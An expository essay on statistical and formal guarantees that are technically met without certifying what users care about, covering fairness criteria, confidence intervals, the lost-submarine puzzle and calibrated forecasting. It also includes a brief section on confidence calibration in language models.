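# Statistical and formal guarantees that hold without the property they were meant to certify

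## What a guarantee says and what it is taken to say

In statistics, machine learning and formal proof, a guarantee is a claim about how a procedure behaves under stated assumptions. The claim is either proved or holds with a stated probability. Statisticians give a guarantee when they report a 95% confidence interval, and engineers give one when they prove that a program meets its specification. Auditors rely on something similar when they certify that an employer selects men and women at equal rates. Such a claim can be exactly true and still give its users no information about what they wanted to know.

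Suppose an employer must hire the same share of applicants from two groups. Each group has 100 applicants, 30 of whom could do the job well, and the employer hires 20 from each. In the first group, the employer reads the applications, holds interviews and checks references, and 18 of the 20 people hired turn out to be good at the job. In the second group, the employer picks 20 people at random, and on average 6 of them will be good at the job. An auditor who compares selection rates will find no difference, because both are 20%. But a capable applicant had a 60% chance of being hired in the first group and a 20% chance in the second.

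Computer scientists call equal selection rates across groups statistical parity, or demographic parity. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) saw some merit in it because it prevents an employer from shutting a group out through a stand-in for membership, such as browsing history. But they rejected it as a definition of fairness, and gave examples in which parity holds while the outcome for individuals is blatantly unfair.

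One of their examples is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which an employer picks unqualified members of a group so that their poor results will justify discrimination later. A less malicious employer who picks at random builds the same bad record by accident. In the example above, a manager who looks back after a year will see 18 successes out of 20 in one group and about 6 out of 20 in the other, and may conclude that the second group is worse at the work, although the two groups were equally able. Dwork and colleagues had also heard that certain firms, knowing that auditors count their minority interviewees, invite enough of them but take less care to invite the best.

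Ignorance can have a similar effect. Dwork and colleagues imagined a group whose culture steers its most talented students into science and engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while the rest of the population does the reverse. An organisation that doesn't know this and looks for talent among economics students in both groups may select the wrong people from the first group, even though it selects them at the rate the guarantee requires.

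*This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) describes how random selection can equalize acceptance rates. In its example, a model accepts 80% of men. For each woman, the operator picks a number from 1 to 10 at random and rejects her if it is 9 or 10. Women then also have an acceptance rate of 80%, although nobody has looked at their applications. Few employers would do this openly, but Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) pointed out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that it can happen unintentionally when a system has little or no training data about one of the groups. Such a system selects well in the group it has data on and poorly in the other, so a designer who forces the two selection rates to match gets something close to random selection in the second group.

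### Certified property, intended property and null procedures

The certified property is the literal content of the guarantee, which in the auditor's finding is that the two selection rates are equal. The intended property is what users want to know and take the guarantee to show, which here is that the employer gave applicants from both groups the same consideration.

The gap between the property a guarantee certifies and the property a user wants depends on the user's question. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that statistical parity is the same as a measure of how well a selected group represents the population, and cites its use in research on the over-representation of minorities in the Dutch criminal justice system. A researcher who wants to know whether the authorities select one group more often than another needs the selection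 rates, so in that case the certified property is the intended one.

A null procedure meets the guarantee without using any information about the intended property. For statistical parity, the null procedure is drawing names from a hat, which produces the required 20% without anyone considering any applicant from the second group. A certificate of statistical parity alone is therefore no evidence that an employer has considered anyone.

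An obvious reply is to choose a better criterion. Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds, which requires the groups to have equal selection rates among people with a good outcome and also among people with a bad one. The employer in the example fails this test on both counts. Capable applicants had a 60% chance of being selected in the first group and 20% in the second. Applicants who could not do the job had a chance of about 3% (2 out of 70) in the first group and 20% (14 out of 70) in the second.

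But Hardt and colleagues noted that a predictor can also satisfy equalized odds without using any information about the applicants, for example by accepting everyone or rejecting everyone. An employer who filled all 40 jobs by drawing names from the hat would pass too, since every applicant would have the same 20% chance.

The same holds for the remedy that Dwork and colleagues preferred, which requires that people who are similar with respect to the task have similar chances of each outcome. They observed that a procedure that gives everybody identical chances always meets this condition, so they looked for the procedure that minimizes the decision-maker's losses among those that meet it. One could argue that a lottery for everybody is perfectly fair, and only useless to the employer. The mixed procedure, careful in one group and random in the other, is a more serious problem for statistical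 parity, because it satisfies parity and is still unfair.

Adding fairness criteria to a checklist helps, but no finite checklist can rule out every difference between two groups. Most such criteria compare an average between the groups, such as the share selected. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) represents the whole difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space of very many dimensions, and each criterion as a measurement of that arrow along one direction. Ten criteria measure ten directions, so an arrow at right angles to all ten measures zero on each. The paper proves that if the groups' data differ at all, for any finite checklist the groups satisfy there is another criterion they violate. A well-chosen list reduces the largest difference that can remain, and a longer one reduces it further, but in the worst case it never reaches zero.

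The theorem assumes a criterion might flag any difference between the groups' data, including differences nobody would call unfair. It therefore rules out a finite certificate that no difference remains. Whether a short list of criteria is good enough for a particular decision is a separate question that depends on which differences matter there.

Some guarantees hold for an even simpler reason. In logic, a statement about every member of a collection is true if the collection has no members. If an employer hired nobody from the second group, then "everyone hired from the second group passed probation" is true, and so is "everyone hired from the second group failed probation". A condition holds vacuously when there is nothing that could violate it, as when an empty answer contains no errors. A null procedure can also satisfy a guarantee non-vacuously. The hat fills 20 real jobs, so the equality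 of the two rates is a fact about actual decisions.

### Procedures and single results

Many guarantees include a probability, which describes how a procedure behaves over many uses. The standard example is the confidence interval, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced in the 1930s. He defined a 95% confidence interval as the output of a procedure that, in repeated sampling, produces intervals containing the true value 95% of the time, whatever the true value is.

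Suppose 1,000 laboratories each measure an unknown quantity and compute a 95% confidence interval for it. About 950 of the intervals will contain the true value. Any one laboratory's interval has fixed ends and either contains the true value or does not. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, recall that Neyman himself considered whether one could assign a 95% probability to an interval already computed, and that he wrote, "The answer is obviously in the negative."

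Morey and colleagues argue that even if 95% of the possible intervals contain the true value, 95% confidence in the one at hand does not follow. They concede that the inference is plausible, but object that it confuses what a researcher knows before seeing the data with what the researcher knows afterwards. The data may show that this particular sample is an unlucky one, and some procedures reach their 95% without using the data at all. *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* quotes a related point from Neyman's collaborator Egon Pearson, that two procedures with different probabilities can produce the same interval. Pearson saw no contradiction in this, because each probability describes the use of a rule rather than the resulting interval.

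Most users do attach the guarantee to the individual interval. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies, with more than 15,000 participants in total, of how students, researchers and professionals interpret statistical results. One of these studies gave 562 Dutch students and researchers six false statements about a single confidence interval. Only about 2% recognised all six as false, and experience made almost no difference. García-Pérez and a co-author later criticised that questionnaire on methodological grounds, but other researchers also found errors when they put different questions to medical residents and nursing teachers in the United States, of whom between roughly 12% and 46% answered correctly.

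### Averages, groups and the order of the data

A guarantee about the long run is marginal, which means it holds on average over all cases but may fail for some groups. A conditional guarantee holds within a given group, or given what someone has already observed. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) illustrates the difference with a doctor whose predictions are reliable on average but poor for all patients under 25.

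Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are under 25, and gives each patient a range for some future measurement. The range is right for all 950 older patients and wrong for all 50 younger ones. Coverage, the probability that the range contains the true value, is then 95% over the whole practice but zero for a patient aged 22. *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) describes the same possibility, with coverage of 0% in one age group offset by coverage above 95% in the others.

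The 95% is a weighted average, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*: 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95%. They show that when there are only a few groups and enough data on each, a statistician can fix the problem by setting the width of the ranges separately for each group, using that group's past cases. The doctor then has a guarantee for patients under 25 as well as one for the whole practice.

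The same is true of selection rates. Dwork and colleagues described an advertiser who shows an advertisement to equal shares of two groups, but picks people likely to want the product in one group and people very unlikely to want it in the other. The selection rates are equal for the two groups as a whole, but not for the people in each group who are likely to want the product.

Guarantees about future cases also need a link between the future and the past. The usual one is exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the data carries no information, so that a new case is like the old ones. Names drawn from a hat without replacement are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, even though each draw affects what remains for the next.

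A courier firm that forecasts its delivery times can use this assumption. Suppose its last nine forecasts were wrong by 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 11, 13 and 16 minutes. If those nine errors and the next one are exchangeable, and no two are equal, then the next error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in order of size, so it has a 1 in 10 chance of being the largest. Before seeing any of the errors, the firm can therefore say that there is a 9 in 10 chance that the next error will be no larger than the largest of the previous nine. Here that largest error was 16 minutes. The argument doesn't depend on how the firm makes its forecasts. Angelopoulos and colleagues use this fact about ranks as the basis for all of conformal prediction, a method that puts ranges with guaranteed coverage around the output of any predictive model.

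### Three ways a guarantee can let its users down

The most familiar failure is a false guarantee. If heavy snow falls on the day of the tenth delivery, that delivery is no longer exchangeable with the nine before it, and the figure of 9 in 10 no longer applies. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* sets the same condition on confidence intervals, whose 95% holds over repeated use "in valid applications". A user can discover this failure by keeping records. Over a snowy winter, more than one in ten of the firm's deliveries would be late.

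A guarantee can also be true but weak. Suppose the weather is normal but the firm forecasts badly, and the largest of its nine errors was six hours. The next parcel will still arrive within six hours of the forecast time with probability 9 in 10, but that is of little use to somebody waiting at home. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that a poor model leads to large prediction sets, potentially even infinite ones. Here the customer can see the weakness because the range is wide.

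The employer with the hat has done neither of these things. No assumption failed, and no statement about the two selection rates could be stronger than that they are equal. But the rates are equal because the employer fixed the number of hires in advance, which is unconnected with the property the guarantee was meant to certify. Any method of filling the places would have produced the same rates, so an auditor would find them equal even after examining ten thousand hires. To discover the problem, the auditor has to look at something the certificate leaves out, such as how the employer chose, or how capable applicants fared in each group.

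## Confidence intervals that ignore the data

A statistician can fix the coverage of an interval in advance, much as the employer with the hat fixed the number of hires. Neyman (1937), in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, defined a confidence interval by two numbers, a lower limit L and an upper limit U, which the statistician calculates from the data. The limits vary from sample to sample, while the quantity to be estimated, θ, is fixed and unknown. The interval from L to U is a 95% confidence interval if

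P(L ≤ θ ≤ U) = 0.95, whatever the true value of θ

and whatever the values of any other unknown quantities in the problem. The statistician then takes three steps: collect the data, calculate L and U, and state that θ lies between them. In the long run, 95% of these statements will be true, even if each one concerns a different quantity.

Neyman compared the statistician to the organiser of a game of chance, and the unknown value of θ to a gambler's choice of bet. Gamblers may bet on whatever they like, but if the bank wins every bet with the same probability, the organiser knows roughly how often it will win without knowing anything about the gamblers. So a procedure can meet the definition of a confidence interval even if its user learns nothing about θ.

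### Intervals from a die

Lumley (2019), in *Confidence intervals*, described a procedure that needs no data and called it valid but stupid. The analyst rolls a twenty-sided die and reports the whole real line if it shows 1 to 19, or the empty set if it shows 20. The whole line always contains the parameter θ and the empty set never does, so the coverage is exactly 95%. This holds whether θ is the mass of a planet or the average income of a town.

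Morey and colleagues describe a 50% confidence procedure that they call the trivial interval. It takes two measurements of the same quantity, θ, and reports the whole real line if the first is larger than the second, and the empty set otherwise. The procedure uses the data only to determine which measurement is larger, and because the measurements are exchangeable, this carries no information about θ. Before the measurements are taken, the interval has a 50% chance of containing θ, but afterwards anyone can see whether it does. A forecaster can make prediction sets empty at random in the same way.

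Banning empty sets, as Neyman arguably did by asking for two limits with U at least as large as L, would not help much. Casella's *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets* recounts an example by the statistician Debabrata Basu that never produces an empty set. In it, θ is somewhere between 0 and 1, and a computer draws a random number, also between 0 and 1, that has nothing to do with θ. The procedure reports the lower half of the range if the number is below 0.05, the upper half if it is above 0.95, and the whole range otherwise. The report is wrong only when it gives the half that doesn't contain θ. That has a 5% chance of happening whichever half θ is in, so the coverage is 95%.

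Besides coverage, Neyman wanted a procedure to include false values as rarely as possible, since an interval is too broad to the extent that it contains them. He called a system of intervals "shortest" if it includes each false value least often among all systems with the same coverage. Statisticians now call the frequency with which a procedure excludes false values its power. The die does very badly by this standard because it includes each false value 95% of the time, as often as it includes the true one.

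Requiring power, or intervals that are short on average, rules out procedures that ignore the data, but it doesn't always single out one procedure to use instead. Neyman proved that no shortest system of confidence intervals exists for most probability models used in practice, and he proposed weaker criteria for those cases. Like coverage, power is an average over samples, so a powerful procedure may still give a misleading interval for the sample at hand.

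### The lost submarine

The standard illustration is a lost-submarine puzzle that Morey and colleagues adapted from earlier statisticians. A submarine 10 metres long lies on the sea bed, with a rescue hatch halfway along it. Two bubbles rise from the submarine, each independently and with equal probability from any point along the hull. The rescuers see where the bubbles surface and want to know where the hatch is.

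An obvious interval is the stretch between the two bubbles. Each bubble is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch, so half the time they come from opposite sides and the hatch is between them. This makes the stretch a valid 50% confidence interval, wherever the submarine lies. Student's t, the textbook formula for a mean, gives the same interval at the 50% level with two observations.

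Now suppose that the rescuers have seen the bubbles and measured the distance between them, d metres. The midpoint between the bubbles cannot be more than 5 − d/2 metres from the hatch, because otherwise one of them would have come from beyond the end of the hull. So it must fall somewhere in a stretch of 10 − d metres centred on the hatch, and every position in that stretch is equally likely. The interval contains the hatch if the midpoint is within d/2 metres of it, which is a stretch of d metres. Therefore

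coverage given d = d/(10 − d) if d is at most 5, and 100% if d is greater than 5.

| Distance between bubbles | Chance that the hatch is between them | Length of the stretch where the hatch could be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 5% | 9.5 m |
| 1 m | 11% | 9 m |
| 2.5 m | 33% | 7.5 m |
| 5 m | 100% | 5 m |
| 9 m | 100% | 1 m |

These figures are consistent with the 50% confidence level. The bubbles are less than 5 metres apart three-quarters of the time, and the interval then contains the hatch one time in three. In the remaining quarter of cases, it always contains the hatch. The overall rate is ¾ × ⅓ + ¼ × 1 = ½.

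The length of the interval is also a bad guide to how much the rescuers know. When the bubbles are 9 metres apart, they must have come from near the two ends of the hull, so the rescuers can place the hatch to within a metre, yet the interval is near its longest. When the bubbles are very close together, the interval is tiny, although the two bubbles give hardly more information than one would.

A more powerful procedure has the same problem. When the bubbles are more than 5 metres apart, the interval between them includes places where the hatch cannot be, and a statistician can trim those off without changing the coverage. The trimmed interval has an average length of 2.5 metres instead of 3.3, and the procedure has more power than any of the others that Morey and colleagues compared. But it can produce the same interval from very different data. An interval from 1 to 1.5 metres could come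 from bubbles that surfaced at 1 and 1.5, in which case the hatch could be anywhere in a stretch of 9.5 metres and has a 5% chance of being in the interval. It could also come from bubbles that surfaced at −3.5 and 6, in which case the hatch is certainly in the interval.

### Relevant subsets

Samples with close bubbles form what statisticians call a relevant subset, a recognisable set of samples on which a procedure's coverage differs from the stated level by at least some fixed amount, whatever the true value is. The idea goes back to Ronald Fisher, who held that a probability applies to the case at hand only if nobody can recognise a subset of cases with a different probability. He used it to criticise Bernard Welch's method for comparing two means, which rejects a true hypothesis more often than its stated error rate when the two samples happen to have equal variances.

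Fisher had no general method for finding such subsets. Buehler (1959), in *Some Validity Criteria for Statistical Inferences*, supplied objective criteria for judging a confidence procedure after the data are in, and Robinson later gave them a general form based on bets. A gambler looks at the data, then decides whether to bet for or against the interval at odds that match the stated confidence. In the submarine case, a gambler who bets against the 50% interval at even odds whenever the bubbles are less than 5 metres apart will win two bets out of three, wherever the submarine is.

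Fraser (1977) objected to this kind of test. The betting strategies of Buehler and his collaborator Feddersen face large losses when assessed in a way he considered balanced, so he did not accept them as evidence against confidence levels. However, the submarine calculation does not depend on the bets, because the 11% at 1 metre is a long-run frequency, just as the 50% is.

*Statistics Wars and Submarines*, a blog post defending confidence intervals, argues that the submarine example is unlike most scientific work. Bubbles cannot come from beyond the hull, whereas most scientific measurements have no such hard limits, and hardly anybody uses 50% intervals. The post also points out that the rescuers have only one line to drop and should drop it at the midpoint, whichever interval they prefer.

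For the t interval with normally distributed data, Casella reports that statisticians have found recognisable samples on which coverage is above the stated level by a fixed amount. But Robinson proved that there are none on which coverage is below that level by a fixed amount whatever the true values are. A scientist who computes an ordinary interval for a mean therefore risks being too cautious on some samples, a much milder fault than that of the interval in the submarine example.

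Morey and colleagues examined a worse interval, which methodologists recommend for ω², the share of the variation in an outcome that is due to differences between groups. The procedure tests every possible value of ω² and keeps those that the test does not reject. In an imagined experiment with three groups of ten people, where the groups turn out to be very similar, the 68% interval runs from 0 to 0.01. A reader would think the experiment had measured the effect very precisely. If the groups are slightly more alike, the procedure rejects every value and the interval is empty, which the software reports as exactly zero. Raising the confidence level to 70% gives the interval some length again. The data are almost the same in all three cases, and a Bayesian interval for the first is far wider.

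James Steiger, who proposed the procedure, and his co-author Rachel Fouladi acknowledged that the interval's length is a suspect measure of precision when either end is at zero. Morey and colleagues still found many papers that reported such intervals without comment.

### What to make of an interval after seeing the data

Neyman held that confidence interval theory does not tell anyone what to believe about a particular interval. In a 1941 paper that Morey and colleagues quote, he described using an interval as choosing to act as though it contained the true value, and denied that this choice expresses any belief about that value. In his view, all the reasoning takes place earlier, when the statistician derives the procedure.

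Neyman's behavioural view avoids any contradiction between the 50% and the 11%, because it assigns neither to the interval in front of the rescuers. But it gives them no reason to prefer a sensible procedure to the trivial one, which has the same error rate, so that reason has to come from the separate requirement of power. Under this view, they would also act on the interval in the same way whether the bubbles are 1 metre apart or 9. Some later defenders of frequentist methods, including the philosopher Deborah Mayo, replaced Neyman's view with one based on how severely the data have tested a claim.

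The defence in *Statistics Wars and Submarines* is closer to how most scientists talk. It is that people with no other relevant information may reasonably use a long-run frequency to judge a single case, as drivers do when they trust a car that has never let them down. But the rescuers do have other relevant information, because they can see how far apart the bubbles are.

In *Confidence as Forecast*, Lee (2026) treats the confidence level as a forecast of whether the interval contains the true value. He scores it the way weather forecasts are scored, by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the interval contains the value and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. In the submarine case, always acting as though the interval contains the hatch amounts to a forecast of 100%, which scores 0.5 on average. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who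 adjusts for the distance between the bubbles, and so gives 33% when they are 2.5 metres apart, scores about 0.12 on average. Neither the forecasts nor the scores require an assumption about where the submarine was likely to be.

Several 50% procedures for the submarine give intervals with the same centre, one inside another. Lee also answered the objection that, if each interval has a 50% chance of containing the hatch, the hatch seems to have no chance of being inside the longer one but outside the shorter one. When Lee simulated two such procedures, each was the only one to contain the hatch about 8.5% of the time, so the hatch was in the longer interval alone in about 17% of cases. Which interval is longer depends on the bubbles, so somebody who sees both has more information than either stated level takes into account.

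The adjustment in Lee's rule works only if intervals of a given length have the same coverage whatever the true value. He concedes that this condition will fail in most real problems, and in those cases he goes back to the stated level. More importantly, someone can forecast coverage accurately without learning anything about θ. Once the die has landed, a forecaster can say with certainty whether Lumley's interval contains the true value, but still knows nothing more about that value. Lee found a mild form of this in the submarine case, where the untrimmed interval gives better forecasts of coverage than the trimmed one, although the trimmed one is the better estimate of where the hatch is.

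### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the hatch's position before the bubbles appear, and updates it when they do. If the prior makes all positions equally likely, the hatch is then equally likely to be anywhere in the stretch of 10 − d metres that the bubbles allow, so the middle half of that stretch has a 50% chance of containing it. This interval, called a credible interval, is 4.5 metres long when the bubbles are 1 metre apart and half a metre long when they are 9 metres apart, so its length reflects what the rescuers know. It is also a valid 50% confidence interval, because it contains the hatch half the time whatever the distance between the bubbles.

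Morey and colleagues recommend that researchers report intervals of this kind. In an earlier blog post, *A parable on confidence intervals* (2014), Morey compared a proof of coverage to a man's answer when his friend needs somewhere to store her boxes. He says he has a vehicle, and shows her his insurance card and a petrol receipt to prove it. Some vehicles can hold boxes, but proving that he has a vehicle doesn't show that his can.

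When Neyman first presented his theory in 1934, the statistician Arthur Bowley wondered aloud whether the confidence was a "confidence trick". Bowley saw that people need to know the chance that the true value is within the limits, and that nobody can work this out without a prior, which is a judgement of how likely each value was to begin with. Neyman wanted a method that worked without such judgements.

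The two schools also rank the procedures differently. The credible interval is 3.3 metres long on average, compared with 2.5 metres for the trimmed interval between the bubbles, and it includes false positions of the hatch more often. Welch concluded in 1939 that the credible interval was not the best way to construct confidence limits. He was right by Neyman's standards, even though the trimmed interval, unlike the credible interval, fails when the bubbles are close together.

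Casella wanted to satisfy both schools. Because people who use intervals draw conclusions from the data they have, he gave priority to a stated confidence that makes sense after the data are in, and wanted as much of the long-run guarantee as that allowed. It is sometimes possible to satisfy both schools, as in the submarine example. In general, though, intervals based on a proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to 1) do not keep their stated coverage for every true value.

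### Choosing an interval for a purpose

Almudevar (2026), in *Revisiting the Lost Submarine Problem*, argued that the puzzle comes from asking for an interval without saying what it is for. If the rescuers have a single attempt, they should aim at the midpoint between the bubbles and don't need an interval. Suppose instead that they will search the whole interval and want a 50% chance of success with the shortest search on average. Almudevar proved that they should then search everywhere the hatch could be if the bubbles are at least 2.93 metres apart. Otherwise, the interval shrinks to a single point and they should not search at all.

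The bubbles are at least that far apart exactly half the time, so the coverage is 50%. The average length is about 2.4 metres, shorter than the trimmed interval's, because the procedure succeeds only when the bubbles are far apart and there is a shorter range to search.

Almudevar called this solution surprising. It resembles the trivial interval in that half the time it certainly contains the hatch, half the time it almost certainly does not, and the rescuers know which case they are in. But its long intervals are informative, unlike those of the trivial interval, because they include only places where the hatch could be.

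Almudevar then considered a different purpose, in which the length of the search matters only when the hatch is in the interval. The best interval for this purpose extends 1.46 metres on either side of the midpoint, or less when the bubbles are so far apart that the hatch must lie within a shorter stretch. He concluded that no method is best for every purpose, and that having several to choose from is an advantage.

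This explains why competent statisticians can disagree about the submarine, and any penalty for length rules out the die. But this doesn't tell readers what to believe about an interval someone else computed. If a crew saw bubbles 1 metre apart and followed the first of these procedures, their "50% interval" would be a single point, and they would be foolish to think it had a 50% chance of being right. Most published intervals also have many readers, who want to use them for different things.

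### Favouring a chosen value

All the procedures for the submarine treat the two directions along the hull alike. Neyman's definition doesn't require this, and a method designed for a practical problem shows what can happen without it. *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas* (Burris and Hoff, 2018) deals with surveys that have only a few respondents in some counties. An interval based on one county's data alone may be too wide to be useful. A Bayesian interval that borrows information from other counties is narrower, but it pulls every county towards the average, and its 95% coverage holds only on average over counties. Coverage can be much lower for unusual counties, which are often the ones policymakers care about. In an example where the variation between counties is about as large as the survey error, the paper's formula gives the Bayesian interval about 41% coverage for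 a county three standard deviations from the centre.

Their alternative starts from the fact that a statistician can build a confidence interval by testing every candidate value of θ and keeping those that the data do not reject. For a 90% interval, each test may have a 10% chance of rejecting its candidate if that candidate is true. The usual method divides the 10% equally, with 5% for measurements that are too high for the candidate and 5% for those that are too low. Burris and Hoff let the division vary from one candidate to the next. For a measurement y with standard error σ, they keep θ if

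y + σz(α(1 − s)) < θ < y + σz(1 − αs).

α is the permitted error (0.10 for a 90% interval), s is the share of that error assigned to measurements that are too low, and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The share s can vary with θ. Coverage remains exactly 90% because it depends only on the test of the true value, and the two parts of that test's error always add up to 10%.

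Burris and Hoff choose the shares so that the interval is shorter when θ is near a favoured value, μ, and longer when it is far away. They tried the method on household radon levels in 196 American counties, estimating μ for each county from the others. If the survey errors follow the assumed model and each county's μ is chosen without using its own measurement, the coverage is exact for every county, however bad an estimate μ is.

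Lumley pointed out that μ can be a value that somebody wants other people to believe, rather than an estimate. He simulated 200 measurements with a true value of 0 and a standard error of 1, and computed a 90% interval from each with μ set to 1. The intervals missed the true value 21 times, about as often as expected from a 90% procedure, but all 21 lay above 0, on the same side as μ. The usual method would have divided its misses about equally between the two sides.

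With these settings, the interval excludes 0 if the measurement is above about 1.28 or below about −3.28. If the true value is 0, a measurement above 1.28 occurs about one time in ten, and one below −3.28 only about once in two thousand. The interval is also narrowest for results that suit the person reporting them. When the measurement is exactly 1, it is about 2.6 wide, compared with 3.3 for the usual interval.

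Lumley could not decide whether he liked this procedure. It uses the measurement and its intervals move with the truth, so it is not a null procedure. But the guarantee limits only how often the interval is wrong, and whoever chooses μ can choose the direction of the errors. Asking for short intervals would not prevent the abuse either, because Burris and Hoff's method gives the shortest intervals on average for somebody who really believes that θ is near μ.

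Morey and colleagues advise researchers always to name the procedure when they report a confidence interval. Here a reader would also need to know the favoured value and how the researcher arrived at it, because the honest county intervals and the slanted ones come from the same formula and have the same coverage.

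## Calibrated forecasts from a forecaster who knows nothing

A 95% confidence procedure uses the same probability every time, while a weather forecaster may say 10% today and 70% tomorrow. The counterpart of coverage for such forecasts is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. To check it, a tester takes all the days on which the forecaster gave, say, a 30% chance of rain and calculates the share that were wet. The forecaster is calibrated if that share is close to 30% and the same holds for every other probability the forecaster uses.

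Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) is the usual reference for this test. The tester needs no theory of the weather, only a record of forecasts and outcomes. Dawid proved that forecasters whose probabilities are consistent with one another must assign probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run, on any set of days that a tester picks using only what was known the day before. So an expert who forecasts the true probabilities will, with probability 1, pass the test in the long run.

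Dawid also noted that calibration alone does not make forecasts good, because a forecaster who always gave the long-run frequency of rain would be calibrated.

### Two calibrated forecasters

Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town. Forecaster A says 30% every day. Forecaster B says 50% on half the days and 10% on the other half. Over 1,000 days, it rains on 250 of the 500 days when B says 50%, and on 50 of the 500 days when B says 10%. Both forecasters are calibrated, but only B's forecasts can help a couple choose a day for an outdoor wedding.

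The Brier score, which is the squared-difference score that Lee used for confidence levels, can tell the two apart. With rain as 1 and no rain as 0, the averages over all days (lower is better) are

A: 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

B: ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.09 = 0.17

where 0.25 is B's average on the 50% days and 0.09 the average on the 10% days.

Meteorologists split this score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

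Calibration error is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days when the forecaster used it. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall frequency of rain, so it is large if the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones. Uncertainty is the overall frequency of rain times the frequency of dry days, here 0.3 × 0.7, and no forecaster can change it.

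Forecaster C in the table below sorts the days exactly as B does, but says 60% where B says 50%, and 20% where B says 10%.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 30%) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B (50% or 10%) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| C (60% or 20%) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

C is more useful than A, even though C fails the calibration test and A passes it. Anyone who has noticed C's habit can subtract 10 points from each of its forecasts to get B's. No such correction would make A's forecasts informative. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, describe forecasting as sorting days into bins and labeling each bin. A calibration test checks the labels but doesn't measure how well the days were sorted, which is the part that takes expertise.

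### Language models that stay near the base rate

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found something similar to forecaster A in language models. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, they put factual and mathematical questions to five Qwen2.5 models and compared several measures of confidence. For one measure, the model chose a label for its confidence, from "certain" to "no idea", and they converted the labels into probabilities. For another, they drew ten answers to the same question and measured how much the answers agreed.

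The models were right on 28% of the 842 questions for which the researchers had every measure. Stated confidence differed from the actual success rate by 3.7 percentage points on average, while agreement between answers differed by 7.0, so stated confidence looks better if one checks only calibration. But its resolution was half as large (0.032 against 0.064) and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147). A forecast of 28% for every answer would have had a Brier score of about 0.20. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question type, stated confidence never exceeded 50% after the researchers calibrated it.

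When Ghosh and colleagues asked the models for their confidence from 0 to 100, the raw answers were 90 or more in 87% of cases. Recalibration can bring such numbers down to the base rate, but if it preserves the order of the answers, it can't make confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. One measure of this ability is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, which would be 50% if confidence were unrelated to correctness. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports 53% to 60% for stated confidence. The Qwen models have at most 7 billion parameters, so the numbers may be different for the largest current models.

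### Calibration whatever the weather

Forecaster A has to know that it rains on 30% of days. A newcomer to the town who doesn't know this could instead forecast, each morning, roughly the share of days that have been wet so far. Dawid pointed out that such forecasts are calibrated as long as the frequency of rain approaches a fixed value over time.

Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) removed even that condition by proving that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated in the long run on every possible sequence of wet and dry days. The guarantee holds with probability 1 over the forecaster's own random draws and assumes nothing about the weather. It holds even if an opponent controls the weather and has seen all the earlier forecasts. This forecaster is in much the same position as the bank in Neyman's game of chance. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), several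 journals rejected the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and it came out seven years after the first technical report.

The forecaster has to randomise because an opponent could defeat any fixed rule. Suppose the opponent knows the rule and makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, and keeps it dry otherwise. Every forecast will then be wrong by at least 50 points. Oakes (1985) proved that every fixed rule is miscalibrated on some pattern of weather. But the opponent cannot do this if today's forecast depends on a random draw that nobody has seen yet. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual set-up, in which the opponent sees everything the forecaster does except the randomisation.

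Hart found a short proof in 1995. It treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker", who decides each day whether it rains. The game lasts a fixed number of days, and the forecaster may use only ten forecasts, from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 percentage points. At the end, the forecaster's penalty is the average gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days it was used.

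Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy. The rainmaker may choose at random, so the forecaster cannot tell whether it will rain, but can work out each day's chance of rain from what has happened so far. The forecaster rounds this chance to the nearest permitted forecast and announces it. Rounding adds at most 5 points to the gap, and over enough days luck adds at most another 5 on average. So for every strategy the rainmaker might use, the forecaster has a reply that keeps the expected gap to 10 points or less.

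This is unsurprising so far, because the forecaster knows the true probabilities. The next step uses a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928 for games in which two players have opposed interests, each has a finite number of strategies, and both may randomise. In these games, if one player has a good reply to each strategy of the other, that player also has a single strategy that is good against all of them. Hart notes that this reasoning is not valid in general, since every child has a mother but there is no mother of all children. By von Neumann's theorem, the forecaster has one randomised strategy that keeps the expected gap within 10 points against any rainmaker, without knowing what the rainmaker is doing.

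Hart also showed that N³ daily forecasts are enough to guarantee an expected gap of at most 1/N. By this formula, 1,000 days are enough for a gap of 10 percentage points, and a million days, or about 2,700 years, are enough for a gap of 1 point.

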